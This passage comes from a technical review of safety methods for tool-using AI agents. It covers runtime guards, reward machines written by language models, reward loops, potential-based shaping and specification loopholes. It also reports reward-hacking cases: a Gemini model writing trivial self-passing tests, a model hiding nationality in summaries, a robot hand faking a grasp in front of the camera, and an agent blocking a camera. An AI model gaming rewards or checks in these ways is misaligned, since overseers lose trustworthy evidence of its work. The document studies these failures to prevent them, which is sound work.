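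LogicGuard drops a rule that the agent triggers too often, in case the rule is too strict. This makes sense for a rule that only saves effort. But an agent that kept trying to delete an unverified database could also cause LogicGuard to drop the safety rule ¬d W v, so an engineer would have to exempt safety rules.

### The "verifier tax"

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found much less benefit from blocking. They tested two small open models on τ-bench, with and without a verifier that could reject a tool call and explain why. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with the policy in its prompt. It blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. But in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly without breaking a rule.

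| Model and tasks | All successes, no verifier | All successes, with verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues summarise this as "enforcement reduces" safe success, and rate the certainty of that claim as very low because it rests on one study. The table doesn't support the claim, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with one. The measured drawback was that the set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

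The 94% figure also needs care, because an audit of the finished runs found violations in at least 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs in all three set-ups. Two of these set-ups had a verifier, so most runs with a verifier must still have contained a violation, and the verifier missed much of what the audit counted.

### Why MENTOR and Agent-C found gains

Sah and colleagues' verifier had to judge each call from text and kept no formal record of which conditions the agent had met. MENTOR and Agent-C instead compute their verdicts from the recorded history and can compare a call's arguments with earlier results.

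The systems also differ in what happens after a block. Sah and colleagues' agents received a criticism and had to work out a permitted action themselves. They rarely managed this, with success after an intervention ranging from nearly zero to about 21%. MENTOR supplies a specific call, and Agent-C makes the model keep generating calls until one passes or its attempts run out.

Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, because Agent-C more than tripled the success rate of Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than both models Sah and colleagues used. But the studies used different models, rules and audits, so their scores are not directly comparable.

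Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, which only blocks, using the same translation procedure to write rules for both. This comes closer to isolating the effect of guidance. Each score is the share of tasks on which all five of Qwen3 8B's runs succeeded.

| Tasks | No guard | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 28% | 19% | 58% |
| Treating patients | 44% | 41% | 69% |
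| Retail | 15% | 33% | 31% |
| Airline | 30% | 35% | 55% |

Blocking alone was enough on retail tasks, while MENTOR did much better on the other three. Guidance is a likely reason, but AgentSpec also reads tool results with fixed keywords instead of a language model, which may explain part of the difference. The scores also vary between experiments. Without a guard, Qwen3 8B scored 45% on the operations tasks in the main results but 28% in this experiment.

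## Reward machines written by language models

A reward machine specifies which behaviour to reward during training, whereas a guard such as MENTOR restrains an agent after training. A language model can now write a complete reward machine from a description of the task.

### From subgoals to a training signal

The model writes a state for each stage of the task, the events that move the machine between states, and the reward for each move. It also writes the labelling functions, usually as short programs. After every action, the training program runs the labelling functions, updates the machine's state and gives the reward.

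The learner chooses each action based on both the world state and the machine state. In the migration, verifying a backup changes nothing on the server, so only the machine state shows whether to verify or delete next.

Suppose the model turns its four subgoals into the machine below, in which "else" covers every event not listed for that state.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
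| u₀ | Backup made | u₁ | 1 |
| u₀ | Else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | Backup verified | u₂ | 1 |
| u₁ | Backup lost | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | Else | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ | Old copy deleted | u₃ | 1 |
| u₂ | Backup lost | u₀ | 0 |
| u₂ | Else | u₂ | 0 |
| u₃ | Customer notified | End | 1 |
| u₃ | Else | u₃ | 0 |

An early delete falls under "else" in u₀ and u₁, so the trace {d}, {b}, {v}, {d}, {n} still receives all four rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 3.90, compared with 3.94 for the planned run, so the learner has almost no reason to avoid the early delete.

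A failure state (a terminal state with no reward) would fix this. But the language model has to identify the event as relevant, or it will leave the event under "else".

### ARM-FM

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write reward machines for simulated games and robot tasks. A generator model receives a description of the environment and the mission, with instructions to reward intermediate progress, use as few states as possible, and collapse irrelevant events into "else". A critic model then checks whether the states enforce the logic of the task, whether setbacks are penalized, and whether the reward sizes could encourage reward hacking. It either approves the machine or lists changes for the generator's next attempt. Another generator and critic write and check the labelling functions, which are Python code.

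A person can take the critic's place in any round. Three groups of tasks needed this:

| Task | What the person changed |
|---|---|
| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | Nothing; a person confirmed the machine after three rounds |
| BlockedUnlockPickup: the same with an obstacle and a box | Nothing |
| Craftium: mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world | Nothing |
| UnlockPickup: unlock a door and pick up a box | Added a move for dropping the key |
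| KeyCorridor: find a hidden key among several rooms | Asked for more intermediate rewards |
| Meta-World: move objects with a robot arm | Rescaled the rewards, because the arm grasped objects without moving them |

In UnlockPickup, as with the early delete, the model described how the task advances but overlooked an event that undoes or spoils it.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared a standard learning algorithm with and without the reward machine on the grid games. They also tested the algorithm with a curiosity bonus, and separately a language model that chose the actions itself. The learner with the machine solved the three hardest games, on which the others made no progress. In Craftium, the learner with the machine regularly gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined the diamond, while the one without it made almost no progress. The machines also raised success on most of the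 robot tasks. Each result is an average of three training runs.

The machine also gives the learner an English instruction for the current state, such as "pick up a blue key". With both the rewards and the instructions, one learner could train on ten tasks at once. A learner trained on two tasks also solved a third that combined familiar subgoals.

In all these tasks, the environment gave its own reward for finishing, and the training program added it to the reward from the machine. A faulty machine could slow the learner down or distract it, but some of the reward still came from the real goal. A migration has no such reward unless an engineer supplies one.

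Creus Castanyer and colleagues had open models of various sizes write reward machines, labelling code and instructions for 1,000 grid tasks, and used another model, Qwen3-30B, to judge the results. Larger models did better, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than at writing correct labelling code. These scores are weak evidence that the machines are correct, because a language model judge may overlook the same missing event as the model that wrote the machine.

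*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) used a stricter test. It had Gemma-4-31B write machines for 12 tasks, ten times each, and compared them with machines written by experts. In 114 of the 120 cases, the two machines agreed on every trace. The other six machines Gemma wrote were malformed, so a parser would reject them. This is a good result, but the instructions stated every condition, as in "always avoid triangles", so the test doesn't show whether the model would add a condition that nobody mentioned.

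An earlier method used the model's automaton only as a hint. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) had a GPT model write an automaton that predicts which sequences of events could earn a reward. The learner then infers the reward machine from experience, considering only machines that fit the prediction. If it earns a reward on a sequence that the automaton rules out, the system prompts GPT for a new automaton, and after a fixed number of attempts it continues without one. The hints sped up learning by about 30% in two case studies. This method can correct GPT's mistakes because the environment already provides the true reward, so it cannot help an engineer who wants the model to define the reward.

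### A loop that pays more than finishing

The migration machine in the table has a worse fault than the early delete. It pays 1 for a backup and 1 for a verification, and losing the backup resets it to u₀ at no cost. The agent can lose the backup whenever it likes, by deleting it. If it repeats "back up, verify, lose" forever, it earns 1 and then 0.99 in the first round, and each later round is worth 0.99³ times the one before. The total is

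(1 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 67

Finishing the job earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ ≈ 3.94

The best policy for this machine is therefore never to finish. The reward for the notification would have to exceed about 66 to change this.

Limiting the length of a run doesn't remove the problem. With 40 steps and no discounting, the agent does best by going round the loop 12 times and finishing in the last four steps, for a total reward of 28 instead of 4. The migration would look successful to someone who checked only the server's final state.

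Loops of this kind have occurred in practice. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Appendix A.5 of *ARM-FM* gives two conditions under which a policy that is optimal for the machine's rewards is also optimal for the original task:

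- No cycle of machine states has a positive total reward.
- The final reward is greater than the total reward of any run that does not finish.

The migration machine breaks both. Subtracting 2 points whenever the agent loses a verified backup would bring the cycle's total to zero. The appendix's test adds up rewards without discounting, so a cycle that passes it can still have a positive discounted return. This cycle would return about 1.00, because the agent earns the points slightly before it loses them, but that is well below the 3.94 for finishing.

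Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that all their machines meet the condition on cycles, but the Meta-World machine in their appendix doesn't. It gives a reward of 0.20 when the gripper is near the object and 0.40 for a grasp, but deducts only 0.40 when the gripper lets go, which returns the machine to its initial state. An arm could therefore gain 0.20 each time it grasped and released the object. Without discounting, 15 rounds would yield more than the 2.90 the machine gives for completing the task, although the environment's own reward for success favors completing it. The paper doesn't report any agent exploiting this loop.

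The printed Craftium machine has a different fault. Its reward list includes transitions that the machine doesn't have, such as going from u₀ to u₁ on finding a diamond. As printed, the machine rewards the agent only for wood. This is probably a printing error, since the agent learned the whole sequence.

The critic model's instructions covered both kinds of fault, but an ordinary program would check for them more reliably. It can compare the reward list with the list of moves and use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find every machine that contains a cycle with a positive total reward.

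Even a machine that meets both conditions can change the best policy. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for finishing and 0.3 for an optional second backup, which sometimes fills the disk and so lowers the chance of finishing from 90% to 80%. The machine has no cycle, and 0.3 is less than 1. Without discounting, the second backup raises the expected reward from 0.9 to 1.1, although the agent finishes less often. The theorem is therefore false as stated when outcomes depend on chance. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a bonus given only once can change which runs the learner prefers.

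### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that avoids these problems. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For a learner with a reward machine, s is the pair of world state and machine state.

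Suppose the migration task gives a reward of 1 for finishing and no other reward. Suppose also that the potential is the number of completed stages, so it is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in u₀ to u₃, and that it returns to 0 when the job ends.

| Step | Reward in the loop | Reward in the complete job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back up: 0.99 | Back up: 0.99 |
| 2 | Verify: 0.98 | Verify: 0.98 |
| 3 | Lose the backup: −2 | Delete the old copy: 0.97 |
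| 4 | – | Notify the customer: 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Discounted total | 0 | 0.97 |

The agent now earns nothing from the loop, however often it repeats it. For completing the job, it earns a discounted return of 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, the same as it would from a single reward of 1 at the fourth step.

This works for any potential. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

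because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run ends, Φ(s_T) is 0 by design. If it never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it, provided the potential is bounded. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left. It is the same for every policy, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

Notifying the customer gives −2, but this is still better than waiting in u₃ forever, which loses 0.03 at every step, or 3 in total. The difference of 1 is the task's own reward.

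*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the potential-based form is necessary, because any other kind of added reward can make the learner prefer a worse policy in some environment. Klassen adds that potential-based rewards also preserve nearly optimal policies. In one of the original paper's experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected, much as in the migration.

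Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the extra rewards affect learning in the same way as different initial estimates of how good each action is. They can speed up or slow down learning, but they cannot fix the task reward. If the task reward already gives credit for backups and verifications and doesn't penalize resets, the loop of backing up, verifying and resetting stays optimal after shaping. An engineer has to move the subgoal rewards into the potential and leave only the reward for completion in the task reward.

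Shaping also does not help when the machine leaves out an event. Without a failure state, the run with the early delete still earns 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which a learner may not reach. Parac and Ardon used potential-based rewards in which a vision model estimated progress towards the next stage. These estimates could speed up early learning, but on one grid task their errors lowered the final success rate.

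Reward code from a language model usually has no such guarantee. Wang, Tang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions directly in Python, without a reward machine. The main failures were "reward flooding", in which the agent collects bonuses without finishing the task, and misunderstandings of the environment's interface. In one game, the agent succeeded 64.4% of the time with no extra rewards and 38.2% with Haiku's first reward function. When Haiku could revise its code after short training runs, success on a larger DoorKey game reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without extra rewards. Much of that improvement came from listing the common failures in the prompt. With matched prompts and three models, revision had no statistically reliable benefit.

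Their warning sign for flooding is an average reward above 0.5 while fewer than 20% of runs succeed. Checking for it requires a measure of success that is separate from the reward. For the migration, an engineer could test each training run against the intent formula and look for runs that fail it despite earning a high reward.

### Labelling errors during training

A reward machine depends on accurate labels. One of GPT-4o's labelling functions in *ARM-FM* marks the goal room as entered whenever the agent is in the five leftmost columns, which is correct only if the room is there. The code includes a comment describing this as an "example check".

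Labels from images are even less certain. Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B to label which propositions were true in pictures of a scene. Since the labels can be wrong, their system keeps a probability for each machine state. It updates these probabilities at every step, using how often the labeller misses each proposition when it is true or reports it when it is false.

Suppose the migration machine is certainly in u₁, and the agent verifies the backup at 10% of such steps. The labeller recognises 90% of real verifications and reports one at 5% of the other steps. When it reports a verification, the probability that one took place is

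(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3

The system then assigns a probability of 2/3 to u₂ and 1/3 to u₁. It gives a reward equal to the change in expected reward, which is 0.67 instead of 1.

The method made the largest difference on tasks in which a robot arm handled a drawer, a window and a cube:

| Task | Success when the system trusts every label | Success with probabilities | Success with true labels |
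|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

Only the closing-and-locking task required recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, the states Gemma labelled least reliably. The machine still helped, since learners rewarded on a vision model's judgement of the whole task succeeded at most 10% of the time. Experts wrote all the machines used in training, so the figures show the effect of the labels, not of machines written by GPT or Gemma.

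Small error rates matter because a run has many steps. If each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, 64% of 50-step runs contain at least one error. On two grid tasks with 2% of labels flipped at random, success rates were 55% and 70% when the labels were trusted, compared with 79% and 85% when probabilities were used.

Training can also make errors more common. A monitor that mistakes a failed verification for a successful one does so only as often as the situation arises, but a learner rewarded for the mistake will seek out the situation. If v is true whenever the verification command exits without an error, the agent may learn to run a command that exits cleanly and checks nothing. In Li and colleagues' formal terms, a learner with an imperfect labelling function solves a surrogate of the real task. Parac and Ardon's method relies on error rates from earlier runs, which could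 become outdated as the agent changes.

### Rewarding language models for the order of tool calls

The learners in these experiments were small networks in simulators. Researchers have also trained language models with rewards for the order of their tool calls, but either people wrote the rules for those rewards or a program derived them from correct runs. The results therefore show that such rewards can teach a procedure, but not that a language model can write the rewards safely.

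In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on simulated versions of the office tools Jira and Confluence. A program scores the model's list of tool calls. It adds points for correct arguments, for reading an item before creating a new one, and for checking the result afterwards. It deducts points for duplicate calls and invented tools, then limits the score to between 0 and 1.

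| Task | Average reward before training | Average reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Confluence page | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Label a Confluence page | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Create a Jira sub-task | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Create a sub-task and a page | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Each task had only 6 to 12 prompts, and the tests reused the training prompts, so the gains may not carry over to new requests.

The rewards also had gaps. In the task that combines both tools, correct arguments are worth 0.90 and completing both halves is worth 0.15. By these figures, a run that does both but skips every read and check still totals 1.05, above the maximum of 1, so the order of the calls doesn't affect the reward once the arguments are right. The trained model did read before writing, although its reward didn't require it.

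A fifth task, changing the status of a ticket, gave a reward of 0.25 for every call, with no penalty for extra ones. One run changed the status nine times and received full marks. The total reward is capped at 1, but any four calls are enough to reach the cap. The reward also contained a labelling error. It checked for the new status code as a number, although the tool's rules required text, so the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost points for following the rules.

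Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, provide better evidence of learning. They use temporal-logic formulas with weights, and score a finished run by

1 − (weight of the violated formulas) / (weight of all formulas)

The score made up half of the reward, and the rest depended on the answer and on similarity to a correct run. Qwen3-4B trained on 300 examples with three to seven calls each. Its accuracy on unseen procedures rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5, and the gains extended to tools with new names.

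Each formula counts once per run, so repeating a backup doesn't raise the score. But a dangerous run can score higher than an unfinished one. If the migration has five formulas of equal weight, F b, F v, F d, F n and ¬d W v, a run that completes all four steps but deletes before verifying scores 0.8, while one that backs up, verifies and stops scores 0.6. The unfinished run scores higher only if the prohibition, ¬d W v, has more than twice the weight of each other formula. If it has more than four times the weight, a run that does nothing also scores higher than the dangerous run.

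*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that language models trained with partial credit also fall into loops, often repeating early steps of an argument and earning the same credit again. To discourage this, it deducts 0.3 from a looping answer, but only if the final result is wrong.

Potential-based rewards could replace such penalties, and some researchers already use them for language models. *SHAPE* (2026) bases its rewards for stages of reasoning on potentials, with a discount that depends on length. *Length Value Model* (2026) explains that the original guarantee holds only if the task and the extra rewards use the same discount factor and the potential stays fixed during training. If the potential comes from a model that keeps learning alongside the agent, the proof no longer applies directly.

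## How every subgoal can be met while the goal is not

A staged loophole is a run that meets every subgoal in turn but fails the intent. It can occur even when a valid proof links the subgoals to the goal, because the proof relies on assumptions about the world that may be false. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines a similar problem for single actions, where each one looks safe in its immediate context but the whole run violates a safety property. For example, an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email. Each action passes a check on its own, but together they leak the credentials.

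### A backup that disappears before the deletion

Suppose the migration produces this trace:

{o, b, k}, {o, v, k}, {o}, {d}, {n}

The agent makes the backup and verifies it. At the third step the backup disappears, perhaps because another team's clean-up job removes files it doesn't recognise. The agent then deletes the old copy and notifies the customer.

The run satisfies F b, F v, F d and F n, and the four events come in the right order. It also satisfies ¬d W v, because the verification at step 2 comes before the deletion at step 4. But neither copy is intact at step 4, so G(o ∨ k) fails.

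The earlier proof that a copy always survives has three premises. Two of them, ¬d W v and o W d, hold on this run. The third, G(v → G k), fails because v is true at step 2 and k is false at step 3. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply when a verified backup can disappear.

The subgoals leave this gap because verification happens at one moment, while the data is safe only as long as an intact copy exists. Once v has been true, the automaton for ¬d W v stays in "released" whatever happens to the backup. A monitor for G(o ∨ k) also gives no warning at step 3, because the old copy is still intact, even though this is the agent's last chance to make another backup.

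### Monitoring the backup or checking it at deletion

One repair is to monitor k after every step and cancel the verification if the backup disappears:

G(¬k → (¬d W v))

If the backup is not intact at some step, the agent may not delete from that step on until it has verified a backup again. The lost-backup run violates this rule at step 4.

The other repair requires k to hold at the moment of deletion, written G(d → k). A guard cannot evaluate this formula in time to block the deletion, because k describes the storage after the step. It can instead read the storage just before it lets a delete command through, which amounts to enforcing G(X d → k). In the lost-backup run, k is false after step 3, so the guard blocks the deletion.

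| When the backup disappears | Monitoring k | Checking k just before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Between verification and deletion | Reports the loss at once, while the agent can still make a new backup | Blocks the deletion |
| Through the delete command itself | Reports the loss when both copies are gone | Allows the command |
| After the deletion | Reports the loss too late | Has no effect |

Monitoring gives earlier notice, which is useful if a new backup takes hours. But a monitor that runs only once an hour can miss a loss just before the deletion, so an engineer who can have only one of the two should choose the check at deletion.

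Requiring k at deletion also weakens the assumption that the proof needs. G(v → G k) covers everything from the verification onwards. If G(d → k) holds, it is enough to assume

G((d ∧ k) → G k)

which says that a backup that survives a deletion stays intact afterwards. Before the first deletion, o W d guarantees the old copy, and from then on this assumption guarantees the backup. The new proof doesn't use ¬d W v at all, so k has to mean that someone could actually restore the backup, and not just that a file exists.

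Neither repair would have saved PocketOS, where one call deleted both the database and its backups. According to TechSpot, the cloud provider's interface did not require confirmation. But the deletion was reversible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the provider restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. With such a delay, an old copy can still be recovered when the monitor reports that the backup is gone.

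A verification can also expire. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses rules that require approval before a destructive action, and suggests tying the approval to the specific object and a time window. For the migration, a similar rule might require the agent to have verified the same backup within the last ten minutes. This leaves less time for the backup to be lost unnoticed, though a clean-up job could still delete it within those ten minutes.

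*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system that checks assistants in cars. The system estimates the current state from the latest observation and the actions taken since then. If one of those actions failed, it marks the affected facts as unknown. A guard for the migration could treat an unknown k as false, but it would still need a fresh reading before the deletion, because an estimate based on the agent's own actions misses changes made by other programs.

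### A later step undoes an earlier one

The Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s, is a classic planning problem with three blocks. A and B are on a table, and C is on A. The planner may move one block at a time, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Let p mean that A is on B, and q that B is on C.

A planner that treats p and q as separate subgoals might start with p. It moves C to the table and puts A on B. To achieve q, it then has to take A off again before it can put B on C. The trace is

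{ }, {p}, { }, {q}

which satisfies F p ∧ F q but never has both true at once. Starting with q doesn't help, because B then sits on C, which still sits on A, and the planner has to take the pile apart to free A. The correct plan mixes the two subgoals. It moves C to the table, puts B on C and then puts A on B, which gives { }, {q}, {p, q}.

The entailment test easily detects this loophole because F p ∧ F q does not entail F(p ∧ q). The mistake is using "eventually" for a state that has to last. F n is enough for notifying the customer, since a notification stays sent, but a block can come off a tower. If a condition has to hold at the end of a run, the formula should require it at the last step.

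Agents trained by reward can exploit this kind of gap. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which agents in the game StarCraft II earned rewards for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. The agents could have eliminated these units, but instead they let the shields recover and damaged them again.

The lost backup is also of this kind if the agent itself caused the loss, for example by clearing disk space at step 3. Checking the plan would reveal the problem if the transition system used for the check includes the effect of clearing space on the backup.

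### A rule whose condition never arises

Suppose a team requires the agent to verify every backup, written G(b → F v). The trace {d}, {n} satisfies this rule because the agent never makes a backup. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the idea in hardware checking to Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure" in 1994. The antecedent is the "if" part of the rule.

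*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple test for vacuous satisfaction. For each condition in a rule, a program writes a second formula that is true exactly when the condition never occurs, which here is G ¬b. A run that satisfies the second formula satisfies the rule vacuously. This isn't always a fault, since a rule about emergencies shouldn't be triggered on most runs. But if no possible run of a plan triggers a rule, someone should find out why.

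The same mistake occurs in ordinary checking code. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined programs that decide whether an agent has finished a task. They found 47 in their own published catalogue that passed when the thing to be checked was missing. One task was to repair a set of accounts. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category, and an empty ledger meets both conditions. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but no program enforced this.

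A check of the backup could fail in the same way, because "every row in the backup matches the original" is true of an empty backup. To prevent this, the check can first confirm that the backup has enough rows, for example by comparing its row count with the original's. For the accounts, Bhardwaj and colleagues listed the original transactions and required all of them to still be present.

After these repairs, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged results in the test set, but they wrongly accepted 23.3% of results with new types of damage. The perfect score mainly showed that the repairs had fixed every flaw exposed by the first test set.

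### The agent makes an assumption false

In the earlier plan check, the engineer replaced F d with F v → F d, so that the agent has to delete the old copy only if a verification succeeds. An agent could satisfy this without ever deleting anything, by damaging its own backup:

{b, o, k}, {o}, {n, o}

No verification succeeds, so the agent is never required to delete the old copy. The run also satisfies G(o ∨ k), but the old copy stays on the server.

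This loophole is well known in reactive synthesis, in which a tool builds a program from a temporal-logic specification. The specification often has the form A → G, where A is an assumption about the environment and G (here a formula, not the operator "always") is what the program must guarantee. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give the example of a robot in a six-cell maze that has to visit two corners again and again, while a moving obstacle sometimes blocks the way. The designer assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners, so the path always clears eventually.

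The synthesis tool slugs found a strategy in which the robot moves into one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever. The obstacle can then no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the implication is true without the robot having to reach both of its own corners.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that, at every point of a run, the environment can still fulfil its assumptions. Their algorithm then finds the strategy the designer wanted, in which the robot waits for the obstacle to pass.

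A formula about single runs cannot express the requirement that a successful verification remain possible. A run without one could result from bad luck or from sabotage, and the trace may be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a checker needs a model of the agent's strategy and of what the environment could have done.

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a check that computes the positions from which a system can make its safety assumptions false. According to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), the loophole cannot arise if the environment can fulfil the assumption whatever the system does. An engineer could bring the migration closer to meeting this condition by keeping backups in storage that the agent can write to once but never change.

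Synthesis tools search systematically for any strategy that satisfies the formula, so their results don't show how often a language model would spoil a backup to satisfy it. But training a model on such a formula gives it an incentive to spoil the backup if that is easier than completing the job.

### False evidence

A labelling function can be wrong about what happened. Suppose it reports

{b, o, k}, {v, o, k}, {d, k}, {n, k}

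but the backup was unreadable from the start, so k was never true. The report is identical to that of a perfect run. No formula over these letters can tell the two apart, however carefully the engineer writes it.

Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold the object when it did not. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

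Similarly, an agent booking travel under the manual that Anand and colleagues use could invent an urgent reason for flying business class. That reason would satisfy the rule if the labelling model labelled it as genuine.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check "self-attested" if the party being checked controls the value the check reads. Their own system required a written reason for every approval. It tested whether the reason was empty by calling a function that belonged to the reason itself, so a specially written object could make that function report that it wasn't empty. Requiring the evidence to exist doesn't help, because the evidence does exist. The checker has to use something the agent cannot influence. For the migration, a separate program could restore the backup on a machine the agent can't access and compare it with the original.

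### Permitted effects that add up

A rule can limit each step and still allow too much in total. If each clean-up may remove at most 1% of the remaining records, 100 clean-ups can remove about 63% of the original records without breaking the rule.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) discusses a budget of €2,000 for three hotel nights. A limit of €600 a night keeps the total within the budget, but it forbids one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which costs €1,900. With a limit of €700, every night can meet the limit while the total reaches €2,100. An exact rule has to track the total. If prices are multiples of €100, an automaton with 22 states can do this, with one state for each possible total from €0 to €2,000 and one for "over budget".

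The system in that paper accepts a booking when the agent supplies a proof that the booking keeps the contract. The agent may then spend €900 on the first night, because €1,100 is enough for the other two nights.

### A condition nobody wrote down

The planned run {b, o, k}, {v, o, k}, {d, k}, {n, k} satisfies the whole intent formula even if the customer loses orders placed since the backup, because no letter represents whether the backup is up to date. Unlike the lost backup case, this one involves no false premise, since the backup is intact and the verification was genuine.

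A checker cannot search for violations of a condition that is in neither the formula nor the model. Someone has to notice the condition first, for instance by listing ways the customer could lose data, as Winikoff recommends. The engineer can then add a letter c for "the backup contains every order" and require G(X d → c). The check at deletion then works as it does for k.

### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

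Training can make an agent more likely to use loopholes if doing so earns reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for that return but not sufficient on their own. If a clean-up job caused the loss of the backup, the loss doesn't fit this definition, because the agent gains nothing from it. Preparing an easy test in one step in order to pass it in the next does fit.

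In their main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short Python problems by first writing ten tests for each problem and then writing code to pass them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained the model ten times with each method.

A second copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code score was the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score.

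Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives the test-writing step credit for the later score. After about 500 training steps, the model exploited this. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and expected output, and its code returned the input unchanged. The tests were correct and the code passed them all, so the model met both subgoals without solving the problem. Later in training, its code often returned a constant.

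MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) used the same scores, but the test-writing step earned credit only for the tests, so the model gained nothing by writing easy tests to help its later code. For the sorting problem, the MONA-trained model wrote code that did sort the list. It scored lower on its own tests than the model with ordinary training, but higher on tests it had not written.

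The experiment is a clean comparison because only the assignment of credit differed, but it was small, with two steps per task. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

**Foresight and outcomes.** In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step i earns

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

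so an early action earns credit for whatever it makes possible later. Under MONA, it earns only

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the agent's action leads to. For the migration, a reviewer would approve a thorough verification because it seems a sensible preparation for deleting. An agent trained on outcomes would earn credit for any verification that led to a completed job, including an empty one.

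This works only if the approval is a prediction. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from its summary whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and MONA prevented this. But when the researchers based the approval on the decisions that a fixed model made from the summaries, the model hinted at nationality again.

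An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert Go players and turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that looks up the expected answer to each test.

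The quality of the approval matters a great deal. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a small grid game from the original MONA paper in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards.

| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
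|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
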